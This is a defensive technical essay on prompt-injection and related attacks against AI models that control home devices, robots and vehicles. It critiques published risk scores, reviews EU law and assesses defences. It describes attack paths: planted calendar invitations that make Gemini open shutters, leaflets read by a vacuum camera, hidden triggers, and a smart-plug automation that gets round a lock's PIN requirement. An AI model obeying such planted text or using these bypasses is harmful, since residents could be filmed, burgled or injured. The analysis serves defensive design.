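Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. Their text lists four critical threats, two very high and four high, which makes 10 of 14, or 71%. The 73% probably comes from their table, which appears to count video streaming twice, once for an attack by invitation and once for an attack by email. That would make 11 of 15.

The ratings contain other small inconsistencies. The text rates the impact of disinformation as minor, which should make its risk medium, but the table lists the impact as negligible and the final risk rating is low. The table also seems to rate an unwanted download as moderate for safety but minor overall. If moderate is correct, the download belongs among the high risks, and the share rises to 11 of 14, or 79%.

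These corrections matter little, because the percentage describes only the threats that the researchers chose to list. A team that listed ten ways to switch on a lamp would get a different percentage for the same product. The final ranking mostly reflects impact, because the likelihood scores barely differ. Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated "very likely", and phishing, which requires the user to hand over personal details, is rated "likely".

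### Scores that nobody measured

The researchers had made these attacks work, so they had good grounds for the first set of scores. But the scores measure how easy the attack is, so "very likely" is a misleading label. None of the six factors covers whether anyone has a reason to try the attack, whether the home has motorised shutters, or how often the assistant obeys the planted text.

Taking the mean also lets easy steps make up for a nearly impossible one. An attack that scored 3 on five factors and 0 for the user's part would average 2.5, the same as the window, even if hardly any user would cooperate. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would avoid this, but nobody has the data to do it.

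The scores after the defences are even weaker evidence. Nassi and colleagues reasoned about what an attacker would need but did not test a protected assistant. They gave all five classes of threat the same six scores, even though they assigned them different defences. The class in which an assistant misuses the tools of a single service has one defence and the class that includes the window has five, yet both score 1.17, although four extra defences would probably make some difference.

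The result is also very close to a boundary. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the mean would be 8/6, or about 1.33, and the attack would be moderately likely. The window's residual risk would be high instead of medium, and the boiler's would be medium instead of low.

Yair's later attack through phone notifications gives some reason to expect higher scores. Suppose an attacker like him needs a laptop (3), an AI researcher's expertise (1), the victim's contact details (2) and up to a month to prepare (1), with the other two scores unchanged. The mean is then (3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 6 = 2.0, which makes the attack likely and the risk from the window very high. These scores are also guesses, not measurements. Google's defences differed from the five in the study, so Yair's success does not directly refute the lower scores, but it shows that the estimate of months of work and a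 cluster of chips could easily be too optimistic.

A designer can allow for doubtful scores by repeating the calculation with each of them one point higher. If the risk moves up a level, they should plan for the higher level until somebody has tested the defences.

The study also changed only the likelihood. For a device, reducing the impact is often easier. A heater that switches itself off after two hours does less harm even if an attack succeeds, and the designer can check that limit with a clock.

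### Severity, exposure and controllability

Nassi and colleagues define safety impact only for the user, which suits their assessment of the risk to people who use Gemini. A scale for devices also has to cover visitors, children and neighbours, and it could borrow a better definition from machine safety. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of the proposal that led to the current Machinery Regulation, define an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone.

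Car engineers have a separate method for faults that nobody caused on purpose. Their standard, ISO 26262, rates each dangerous failure on three things:

- **Severity:** How badly could the failure injure somebody?
- **Exposure:** How often is the vehicle in a situation where the failure would be dangerous?
- **Controllability:** How likely is it that the driver or somebody else at risk could act in time to avoid the harm?

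The combination determines how much care the standard requires in designing and testing the part. For example, a fault that locks the steering is worse on a motorway than in a car park, because the injuries would be worse and the driver would have less time to react.

These questions separate cases that a single rating for "heating off" would merge. In May, a healthy adult whose heating is off can put on a jumper. In January, the same command could kill a frail person who can't reach the thermostat. Severity is higher in the second home, and controllability is lower unless a carer visits every morning and would notice. The Gemini scale can record the threat to life as a critical safety impact, but it can't record the difference the carer makes. Its operational rating measures how easily somebody can undo an action, not whether anyone will notice in time.

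Rating exposure takes more care when the cause is an attack. If a heater is dangerous 1% of the time, about one accidental fault in a hundred will occur at a dangerous moment, but an attacker may be able to choose such a moment. The designer should therefore assume the dangerous situation exists, unless the attacker can't control the timing, as in the calendar attack.

An attacker can also reduce controllability. For example, a former partner who turns off the heating can change the password, which removes the occupant's easiest way to turn the heating back on. The rater should therefore count only means of recovery that the attacker can't reach, such as a wall switch.

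### Many homes at once

The Gemini scale also rates the harm to a single victim, so the rating stays the same however many people receive the same invitation. If 600,000 households each lost $65 to a boiler, the total would be $39 million, but the scale would still rate the financial impact as minor.

High-powered appliances can also cause a different kind of harm when many are attacked together, because they can disrupt the electricity grid. A grid must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and a sudden mismatch changes the frequency of the current. *Smart Grid* (2022), a survey of attacks on power networks, describes research in which an attacker controls many air conditioners, ovens and heaters to manipulate total demand, with possible results ranging from higher operating costs to a blackout. *Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet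 Attacks* (2024) adds two intermediate outcomes, in which generators disconnect or operators have to cut off some customers to protect the rest. According to *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018), the failure of one power line can also lead to the failure of others over a wide area.

*Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) cites Mirai, malicious software that took control of up to 600,000 connected devices. If that many 2-kilowatt heaters came on together, demand would rise by 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Whether a grid could absorb the jump depends on its size and the time of day. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) cites a finding that lockdown cut South Africa's peak demand by 20.2%. At that lower peak, the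 same heaters' share of demand would be about a quarter larger.

This research covers what happens to the grid once an attacker controls the appliances. The 2021 paper does not model how anyone would take them over, so it is not evidence that planted text could do it. The calendar attack would be badly suited to this because the devices have to switch at the same moment, and the invitation takes effect only when each user happens to thank the assistant. The boilers would come on one by one over several days, with little effect on the grid.

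A compromised online service that many assistants use, or a compromised system at the company that runs the assistant, would be a more serious candidate. Through either, one attacker could reach many homes quickly. A household can't do much about this and has little reason to rate it. The manufacturer has good reason to, because it knows how many devices it has sold and how much power they use. It should give each threat a second rating for the case where every device receives the same command at once, and that rating should include harm to people who own none of its products. For example, if heaters switching on together caused a power cut, it could stop a neighbour's breathing machine.

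### What European law requires

Two European Union laws require manufacturers to do some form of this exercise. Both are based on the size of the harm and its probability.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **11 September 2026** | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| **20 January 2027** | The Machinery Regulation |
| **11 December 2027** | The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, including risk assessment |
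| **2 August 2028** | Deadline for adding requirements on high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation |

The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the result at every stage from planning to maintenance. The Act defines risk as a combination of the size of the loss or disruption and the likelihood of the incident. Manufacturers must minimise the effects of any incident, including those on users' health and safety. The assessment must show which of the Act's security requirements apply and how the product meets them. Manufacturers must document the assessment and update it as appropriate during the support period, when they have to deal with the product's security flaws.

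The duty to consider "users" leaves a gap like the one in the Gemini scale, which the Act's explanatory recitals partly close. The European Union accepts there that a compliant product can still endanger the health or safety of "persons", and says authorities should act when it does. A manufacturer that has considered only its customers could therefore still face action over an injured visitor.

The same recitals allow manufacturers to assess ordinary products themselves, and many will. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* (October 2026) reports that the rules are stricter for products that the Act classes as important or critical. In the lower class of important products, manufacturers can assess their own products only if they follow recognised standards or an approved certification scheme, and the standards were not yet available. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*, a promotional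 article from the same month, reports that the standards body ETSI had finished 17 final drafts in August, including one for smart home assistants, but that the drafts still had to go through consultation and approval.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance in July 2026 that includes 67 practical examples and covers risk assessment, among other topics. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Act's main duties apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* says the reporting duty still covers products already on the market, and that manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours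 of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw. The Act does not cover cars, because it excludes products that fall under the European Union's vehicle safety regulation.

The Machinery Regulation covers physical danger more directly. In its proposal for the regulation, the European Commission defined risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury or damage to health. An industrial robot with a network connection will normally come under both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. A connected thermostat comes under the Cyber Resilience Act alone. The maker of a household robot has to check whether the Machinery Regulation applies, because it excludes some domestic appliances.

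The new EU machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. Some guides still give 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists the official correction to the later date. One change, according to Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, is that designers must protect a machine's control system against deliberate or accidental outside interference. The newspaper cites the Cypriot labour inspectorate, which gives hacking and malicious software as examples.

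The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter about machine learning that performs a safety function. A European Parliament summary lists safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning among the higher-risk categories. A language model that only chooses a robot's tasks might not count as a safety component if separate software keeps the robot from hitting people. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the EU will move its requirements for high-risk AI in machines into this regulation by August 2028, and the existing health and safety requirements apply until then. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers not to wait for new standards. Manufacturers have to assess risks against current technical standards, and to avoid liability they should also consider the state of science, which presumably includes published attacks on language models.

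CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone the two cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, because the requirements were unclear and had no accompanying standards. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed a delay, and the EU does not appear to have adopted one.

The complaint about clarity is partly justified for language models. A planted invitation alters no software, so it is unclear whether it counts as interference with the control system. A manufacturer would be wise to assume that it does, since a person under a moving robot arm is in the same danger either way.

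## Which controls interrupt which attacks

A defender can interrupt an attack at any stage between the arrival of hostile text and the movement of an actuator. Early controls have to detect hostile text, which attackers can disguise. Late controls can work without detecting the attack, but they stop only the physical harms that someone anticipated.

### Filtering what comes in

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five defences for Gemini, on top of training the model with examples of attacks:

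- **Classifiers:** Programs trained to detect hostile instructions remove the emails or files that contain them. If every item is hostile, Gemini gives no answer.
- **Reminders:** Extra instructions around the outside text tell the model to stick to the user's task.
- **Link checks:** Gemini removes suspicious web addresses and doesn't load outside images, because either could carry private data to an attacker.
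- **Confirmation:** Gemini asks before some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
- **Notices:** Gemini tells the user when a defence has blocked something.

Nassi and colleagues write that these defences either didn't work or weren't yet in place during their attacks. Google replied that it had since extended confirmation to actions that control devices.

An attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets past a classifier, which has to recognise wording it has never seen. According to SecurityWeek, attacks that adapted to the defences of Gemini 2.0 had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find such weaknesses before attackers do.

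Google has since changed how it maintains these defences. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) concedes that the problem can't be solved once and for all. Google now keeps its rules on confirmation, links and combinations of tools in a central program, where it can edit them faster than it can retrain a model. It also generates variations of each newly discovered attack, retrains its classifiers on them, and compares results with a defence switched on and off. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates. The account covers office products such as Gmail and Docs, so it is poor evidence of how well Google protects a lock or a boiler.

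Fixed rules are an alternative to trained classifiers. Nassi and colleagues suggest blocking text that contains the @ sign, which calls up one of Gemini's agents. They argue that such rules are harder to trick than a machine-learning model. But at least two of the titles they planted, which opened a web page and a Zoom call, don't contain the sign. The rule would presumably also block a harmless title that includes an email address. Fixed rules were also the weak part of Dorzhiev's filter.

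PromptShield Home tests the harder decision of whether anyone meant a sentence or gesture as a command. Zhang and colleagues acted out 17 short scenes in a home, including television speech, people talking to each other and text on a screen. In 14 scenes, the correct response was to do nothing or ask the user. In the other three, which involved a real fall and two clear commands, the correct response was to act.

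| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Right actions (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple detectors**, such as a wake word | 14 | 3 |
| **Vision model** | 0 | 0 |
| **Vision model with speech transcripts** | 4 | 0 |
| **Three specialist roles**, each played by a model | 0 | 0 |
| **One model judging between two others** | 1 | 1 |

The researchers worked out what simple detectors would do in each scene without running any. A program that never acts would be right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82%), matching the best score of any system they tested. None of the language-model systems raised the alarm for the real fall.

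Zhang and colleagues calculate that a system that always chose correctly between the detectors and the vision model would be right in 16 scenes. They haven't built one, and the figure means little because the detectors always acted and the vision model never did, so choosing between them is the same problem as deciding whether to act. They also suggest that a motion sensor could detect falls while a language model filters out false alarms. In their tests, that filter would have blocked or delayed the only genuine alarm.

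PromptShield Home is therefore a way to measure filters, not one that a household could install. Its main lesson for designers is to count wrong actions and missed commands separately.

### Rules between reading and acting

Other controls limit what can happen after hostile text reaches the model. The most direct one requires the user to confirm any device command once the model has read outside material. Software can enforce this without judging whether the material is hostile. Nassi and colleagues propose a similar rule for memory that stops the assistant from saving anything about the user after a tool has brought in outside data.

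The confirmation rule has to last as long as the outside text stays in the prompt, whereas Gemini's earlier version lapsed after one turn. With a lasting rule, an assistant that read out the calendar at breakfast would ask before switching any lamp until somebody started a new conversation. A designer could reasonably exempt lamps and keep the rule for locks, ovens and heaters.

Nassi and colleagues also suggest running each request twice, once with the outside data and once without, and checking with the user when the results differ. In the calendar attack, when the user says thanks, the assistant opens the shutters if the planted title is in the conversation and does nothing if it isn't. Comparing the two runs reveals the attack regardless of how the attacker worded the title.

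However, many legitimate requests would fail the same test. If a resident asks for the oven setting in a recipe, the result will change when the recipe is missing. Running the model twice also doubles the computation, and the two runs may differ by chance. Comparing only the device commands and ignoring the wording of the replies would be more practical.

A third proposal is to limit *chaining*, in which one request sets off a series of tools. The assistant would be allowed to start only one agent each time the model runs, and would need confirmation before using a second tool from the same agent. This would stop an invitation from opening the shutters while the assistant is still reading the calendar, but not the attack that Nassi and colleagues demonstrated, in which the calendar agent ran after the user's question and the home agent ran after the user's thanks. Because each run started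 only one agent, the software has to count agents across the whole conversation to catch this attack.

The researchers tested none of these measures, and their residual-risk scores are estimates.

### When asking a person works

Several of these rules end by asking the user to confirm an action, so their value depends on the answer. Confirmation works best for a rare action, such as unlocking the front door, when the person has time to think and understands what will happen. Ordinary software should write the question, because an attacker may be able to influence the wording if the model writes it. The question should name the device, the action and any outside text involved. A button labelled "Unlock front door" would also be harder to misuse than the spoken "yes" that Yair exploited.

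People also learn to approve without reading. If an assistant asks for confirmation ten times a day and one request in a year comes from an attack, "yes" is the right answer to 3,649 of the 3,650 requests. A resident who says it automatically saves time and is almost never wrong. None of the studies of Gemini or PromptShield Home measured how often residents would approve an attack, so they don't show how much protection confirmation gives in practice.

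Some models would make this habit worse. In PromptShield Home, a model that processed both sound and video sent the user a question in 14 to 17 of the 17 scenes, depending on its other inputs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one version of the test with different random settings, the model's decision changed in 16 scenes. The questions therefore didn't show that the model had detected anything suspicious.

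Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the attacker answers. A partner who turns off the heating in someone else's room will also confirm the command. The request would have to go to the person in the room, who may be afraid to refuse.

There is usually no time to ask the driver of a moving vehicle to confirm an action. If the driver needs three seconds to hear a question, look at the road and answer, the car travels about 42 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, or 92 metres at 110. Confirmation can protect a change of destination, which can wait for a minute, but not the choice between braking and driving on, because the car has to do one or the other while it waits. Confirmation is more practical for a slow delivery robot, which can usually stop until it gets an answer.

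Nassi and colleagues also propose a countdown with a cancel button, which has the same weakness. They left it out of their risk calculation because it makes the user responsible for noticing the attack, and they recommend it only as a last resort. They would also let users reverse an action. That is enough if an attack switches on a lamp, but if it opens a shutter, closing the shutter doesn't erase a photograph already taken through the window.

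### Checking the plan

A program can check a plan for harm without knowing whether a sign, an email or the model's supplier made the plan harmful. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model for this check. Some of the same researchers created the hidden triggers in MuTRAP.

The check is designed for plans in which each step looks harmless. For example, a robot puts a container of medicine in a cardboard box, does something else, and later throws the box away. PROTEA works in four steps:

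1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't use from the description of the room.
2. The checking model receives the next action, the current state of the remaining objects and the earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious.
3. If it is, the robot stops and has to make a new plan.
4. Otherwise the model works out how the action changes the objects, stores the result, and goes on to the next action.

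To test it, the researchers took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them, using 91 examples they had written. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

*Precision* is the share of rejected plans that were harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful plans that the checker rejected. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler check in which the model reads the whole plan once.

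| Checking model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| **Grok-3-mini** | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these models, checking each step caused more false alarms and caught almost no additional attacks. Harmless actions looked suspicious in isolation. The models flagged the robot for walking towards a bin, switching on a light after switching another off, and throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

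PROTEA did help three models that were worse at the task. Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral and Phi-4 had recall of 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% when they read the whole plan at once, and the step-by-step check raised it substantially. Altaweel and colleagues suggest that these models lack training in step-by-step reasoning, but they can't verify how companies trained the models. A designer therefore has to test the method with the particular model that will do the checking.

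Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls the system "reasonably accurate" in Popular Science, but even a good checker would raise mostly false alarms in a home, because harmful plans are much rarer there than in the test. Suppose a robot carries out 30 plans a day, one plan in 10,000 is harmful, and the checker wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones. The household would get about three false alarms every two days and only about one harmful plan a year, so the resident would probably switch the checker off.

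The check also takes time, since each approved action needs two calls to a model. If the check runs while the robot is working, the robot may stop too late to leave the room safe. In one harmful plan from the tests, the robot pours detergent into a drinking glass and then from the glass into a coffee maker. If it stops before the second step, it leaves a glass of detergent on the table.

The team also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, which threw the medicine away. This shows that such a plan can work outside a simulator, but it doesn't measure how well PROTEA would stop it, especially when a camera has to identify the objects.

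### Why a second model may share the weakness

PROTEA assumes that the checking model is trustworthy. But if that model's input includes text from an attacker, it also has to distinguish instructions from data, and it may fail in the same way as the planner.

Risk can be much higher when the same wording misleads both the planner and the checker. Suppose 20% of attacks make the planner produce a harmful plan, and the checker misses 10% of harmful plans. If the two failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of attacks get past both. But if the shared weakness makes the checker miss half of the plans that come from successful attacks, 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% get past both.

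Some evidence suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. In PromptShield Home, sampling one vision model three times and taking a vote gave exactly the same scores as using it once. When Zhang and colleagues gave three copies of one model different roles, all 51 of their votes were to do nothing, even after the real fall. Models from different companies can also share a weakness. All six in the PROTEA tests were worst at noticing when a robot threw away something important, such as keys or a wallet. None of these tests used text designed to fool two models at once, so they don't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

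Having a model check a plan before it is carried out can still be useful, even if the same model wrote the plan. Checking a plan is more like answering a question than controlling a robot arm, and Grover's tests suggest that a model may therefore reject a plan it would otherwise have carried out.

The designer can make the failures less alike by giving the checker different information. It could receive only the action, the object and the place, with no text from an email or a sign. Where possible, ordinary code should make the final decision, because persuasive wording has no effect on code that compares two room numbers.

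### Authorised as well as safe

A plan checker that looks only for danger will approve a harmless action that nobody requested. In AuthGuard-R, Chepuri and Srivastava add a separate check of whether the owner authorised the action. The check starts from a *mission*, a structured record that lists the robot's permitted actions, objects and places, any limits on speed or force, and an expiry time. The operator confirms the mission and signs it digitally, so the software can detect any later change.

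Ordinary code then checks every action the model proposes against the mission. A separate safety check decides whether the action is physically acceptable, and the robot moves only if the action passes both checks. A sign therefore can't change the destination, and a genuine change needs a new signature.

The first test used 11 unauthorised actions and seven authorised ones, all written by the researchers. The safety check alone accepted all 11 unauthorised actions because the researchers had chosen them to be physically safe. With the authorisation check added, the system rejected all 11 and still allowed the seven.

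In the second test, language models proposed the actions after reading planted instructions. The attacks either followed fixed templates or came from another model that revised them after each attempt.

| Planner | Attack | Followed the attacker | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
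| **Qwen2.5 7B** | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The check gave the same result for very different planners, which is a good argument for keeping authority outside the model. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an attack counted only if it changed something the mission protects, and the code compares exactly those things. Only a programming error or a gap in the mission could have caused a failure.

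Such a gap appeared during development. The robot should have returned to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that condition, so the software accepted an order to return that it should have rejected. After the researchers added the condition, the software rejected the same order. Writing a complete mission for a household, where people keep changing their minds, would be much harder than writing one for a delivery.

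For riskier actions, the design requires more than one approval. One operator might be enough for a public corridor, while a restricted area would also need a supervisor. Each approval covers only one action, so permission to enter one room doesn't extend to others. Chepuri and Srivastava expect waiting for a supervisor to take longer than the computation, but they haven't measured it.

The method could have stopped the calendar attack if the software had fixed the assistant's permissions before the model read any event titles. A user who asks what is on this week and then says thanks has authorised the assistant only to read the calendar. But few people would sign an authorisation every time they wanted a lamp turned on, so a household would need standing permissions. A broad one, such as letting the assistant adjust the shutters whenever it seems useful, would permit the attack again.

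AuthGuard-R also enforces whatever the operator signs, so it can't stop an owner who authorises something cruel. If the robot's estimate of its location is wrong, AuthGuard-R may approve an action in a room where the operator didn't authorise it.

### Limits that no text can change

The last place to stop an attack is the actuator or the hardware around it. For example, a water heater can have a cut-out that disconnects the power when the tank gets too hot. The cut-out responds only to temperature, so it works the same way whether a stranger, a resident or a faulty thermostat caused the overheating.

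Some limits described as physical depend on software, unlike a gate across the stairs, which has no settings for an attacker to change. A robot's speed limit may be a software setting, and a restricted zone on its map protects a room only if the robot locates itself correctly. The robot dog in the RoboPAIR tests had obstacle avoidance, but its language model could switch this off. For each limit, the designer should trace who can change it and through which tool, app or update.

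Useful limits depend on the device:

- **Window:** A metal stop lets it open only ten centimetres, which is too narrow for a burglar or a child.
- **Heater:** A separate timer turns it off after two hours.
- **Heating system:** A second thermostat keeps the flat above a minimum temperature, even if the assistant turns the heating off.
- **Robot arm:** The motor controller caps speed and force, and the power cuts out when somebody opens the guard around it.
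- **Vehicle:** A distance sensor applies the brakes without asking the language model.

These limits also restrict the owner, who may want to open a window fully in hot weather. Automatic limits can create new dangers, such as a humanoid robot falling when it loses power. Popular Science reports that Neura Robotics is designing its robots to collapse onto themselves if a joint breaks and they can't balance, so that they don't topple onto someone. It also reports that Nvidia is working on chips that would interpret a robot's surroundings and stop it in unsafe conditions. Such a chip might be useful, but it is less dependable than a switch that reacts to heat because it has to interpret the scene correctly.

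The main weakness of a physical limit is that many harmful actions are normal movements. A lock's bolt moves the same way whether it opens for a guest or a burglar. Many of Blindfold's harmful movements stayed within the limits of a real robot arm's safe mode.

### Attack paths and controls

In the table, "Blocks" means the control would stop the attack if it worked as designed, "Partly" means it would stop some versions of the attack, and "Open" means it leaves the attack path open. Most entries are judgements based on how the controls work, because few researchers have tested the controls against these attacks.

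Each row shows which controls to combine. A planted invitation gets past the plan check and the physical limit because opening a shutter is neither a suspicious plan nor a dangerous movement. The designer therefore needs confirmation or authorisation as well. None of the controls prevents a false warning from stopping a robot, since they all allow the robot to stop. For that attack, the designer has to compare the warning with other sensors and make sure somebody notices when the robot has stopped.

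| Attack path | Input filter | Confirmation after outside text | Plan check | Authorisation check | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invitation or message opens a shutter** | Partly | Partly | Open | Blocks | Open |
| **False memory unlocks a door later** | Partly | Partly | Open | Blocks | Open |
| **Sign sends a delivery robot to the wrong room** | Partly | Partly | Open | Blocks | Open |
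| **Sign tells a car to drive at an obstacle** | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Blocks |
| **Shouted false warning stops a robot** | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| **False range reading misdirects a robot** | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| **Authorised user asks for something harmful** | Partly | Open | Partly | Open | Partly |
| **Supplier's hidden trigger changes a plan** | Open | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly |
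| **Printed pattern misdirects an arm that has no readable plan** | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| **Intruder alters a command after the checks** | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |

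## A worked threat model for one home

The controls a household needs depend on its devices, its visitors and its assistant's rules. This example uses an invented flat and illustrative scores, but real product rules.

Nadia and Paul live in a ground-floor flat with their six-year-old daughter. A cleaner comes on Thursdays, and Nadia's teenage nephew often visits. Their assistant runs on Home Assistant and uses another company's language model. It reads both adults' email and a shared calendar, and it controls the front-door lock, the shutters, the oven and a robot vacuum with a camera. When the vacuum gets stuck, it sends the assistant a photograph so that someone can ask what is in the way. Paul set everything up and has the only administrator password. He gave the model control of all four devices and did not set a PIN.

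### What current products allow

Google and Amazon would have made it harder for Paul to give the model control of the lock. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, requires a PIN to unlock a door, open a garage, gate or window, turn off a camera, disarm an alarm, or restart a router. The maker's own software can check the PIN. For other devices, makers can ask for a spoken "yes" instead, but Google advises against this for security devices. Shutters, ovens and vacuums are not on the list, so a maker can let them respond immediately.

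That guide describes the older Google Assistant. According to Google's instructions for connecting the Gemini phone app to a home, the app can't unlock doors or complete any action that needs a PIN, but it can open shutters and start a vacuum. It can also control every device the user's account can reach, including any added later. Google warns people not to rely on it where someone could be hurt if a device fails to start or stop. Even so, Google (2026) announced in March that people could preheat an oven by voice through Gemini for Home.

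The smart lock maker Nuki tells customers they can't currently lock or unlock a door by voice through Google Home, because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. However, Google's *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* includes a command to lock all the doors. Google requires a PIN only for unlocking, so whether locking works may depend on the make of lock.

Some owners want voice unlocking back. In the forum thread *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe complained that he could no longer unlock his door from his car. Another member suggested an automation that unlocks the door whenever an unused smart plug turns on. Anyone who got Gemini to turn on that plug could then unlock the door without a PIN.

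Alexa cannot unlock doors until the owner enables the feature. Solity (2026), a lock maker, tells customers to create a four-digit PIN for unlocking by voice, and Tapo requires a code by voice or on Amazon's Echo Hub. According to an older Consumer Reports article, Alexa disabled the feature after three wrong PINs. For cars, Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires a PIN or one-time password that depends on voice recognition, or a PIN managed by the carmaker. According to the lock maker Schlage, owners can also include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a saved set of actions. They should test whether the routine still requires the PIN, and what Alexa does when someone asks it to start the oven.

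Home Assistant relies mainly on the list of devices that the owner exposes to Assist. Its *Best practices with Assist* says that no device is on this list until the owner adds it. *Exposing entities to Assist* says that this prevents people from accidentally operating locks and garage doors.

Some owners report otherwise. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes more than 300 items that Home Assistant exposed by default. In *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, an owner who added a network switch found all 69 of its ports and interfaces on the list. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected no door locks on the list but found one of the two there. These reports may describe older versions or particular settings, but they give Paul good reason to read the list himself.

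The list also doesn't show everything the model can do. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that a script, a saved series of actions, becomes a tool the model can call directly. A script that lets the cleaner in would presumably still unlock the door after Paul took the lock off the list. Developers can also write interfaces that give a model more access than the built-in interface does (Home Assistant, 2024).

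### How assistants tell voices apart

Google lets up to six people in a home register their voices with its Voice Match feature. In a larger household, it suggests starting with those who need particular limits, such as children and guests. In *Can speakers only allow voice match users to activate Smart locks?*, jwizard95 worried that a stranger outside could tell a speaker to open the door. A Google community specialist replied that Voice Match should block an unknown voice, but that this depends on how the makers of the speaker and the lock implement it. The protection also disappears if someone turns Voice Match off, because the assistant then can't recognise that person, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

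In Gemini for Home, Google lets household managers restrict spoken searches of camera recordings to recognised voices. Gemini always filters answers for a child whose voice it recognises, but the filter covers sensitive topics and may not stop the child from starting an oven. If the owner turns on Continued Conversation, the microphone stays on for a few seconds after each answer, and guests can use the feature too.

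Parents register a supervised child's voice through Family Link, Google's parental-control app. But according to Google's release notes, in late May 2026 a home with a Family Link child account still couldn't join early access to Gemini for Home, so families with young children could be the last to get it.

Nadia and Paul's assistant does not distinguish between voices at all.

### Devices, sources and authority

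The first step is to list what each device could do at its worst, leaving out effects that depend on several unlikely events.

| Actuator | Worst credible effect |
|---|---|
| **Front-door lock** | Opens while the family is asleep, and an intruder walks in |
| **Shutters** | Rise while somebody outside is filming |
| **Oven** | Heats a plastic tray that someone left inside, and starts a fire |
| **Robot vacuum** | Trips somebody, or carries its camera into a bedroom |

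The next is to list everything that can reach the model, who can write it, and where it gains authority.

| Source | Who can write to it | Where it gains authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech** | Residents, visitors, the television, anyone near an open window | The transcript enters the prompt as the user's request |
| **Email** | Anyone who has the address | The assistant reads out new messages |
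| **Calendar** | Contacts, and strangers if the settings allow it | A resident asks about the week |
| **Vacuum's photographs** | Anyone who can leave paper on the floor | The model reads the paper while identifying the obstacle |
| **Recipe pages** | The site's owner, or someone who has broken into it | A resident asks the assistant to follow the recipe |
| **Saved memories** | Anyone whose words the assistant saves | The entry comes back later as a family preference |
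| **Device names, scripts and standing instructions** | Paul | They are in the prompt, or available as tools, from the start |

The vacuum's photographs are the easiest source to overlook. A stranger can push a leaflet through the letterbox onto the hall floor, where the vacuum cleans, and its camera can pass the text to the assistant. Anyone listing the ways to send text to the assistant would miss the letterbox unless they first worked out what the camera sees.

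All these sources end up in the same prompt, so a line on a leaflet could make the model unlock the door as easily as Nadia's own request could.

### Eight threats

The scores use the scale from the Gemini calendar study, with two changes. The safety rating covers everyone in or near the flat. The impact rating also includes the effects of one further act by a person, such as walking through an unlocked door. The six scores are for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation and the user's part, in that order.

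| Threat | Scores | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paul follows Nadia around with the vacuum's camera** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00, very likely | Critical (privacy) | Critical |
| **A passer-by calls through a window and the door unlocks** | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.83, very likely | Critical (safety) | Critical |
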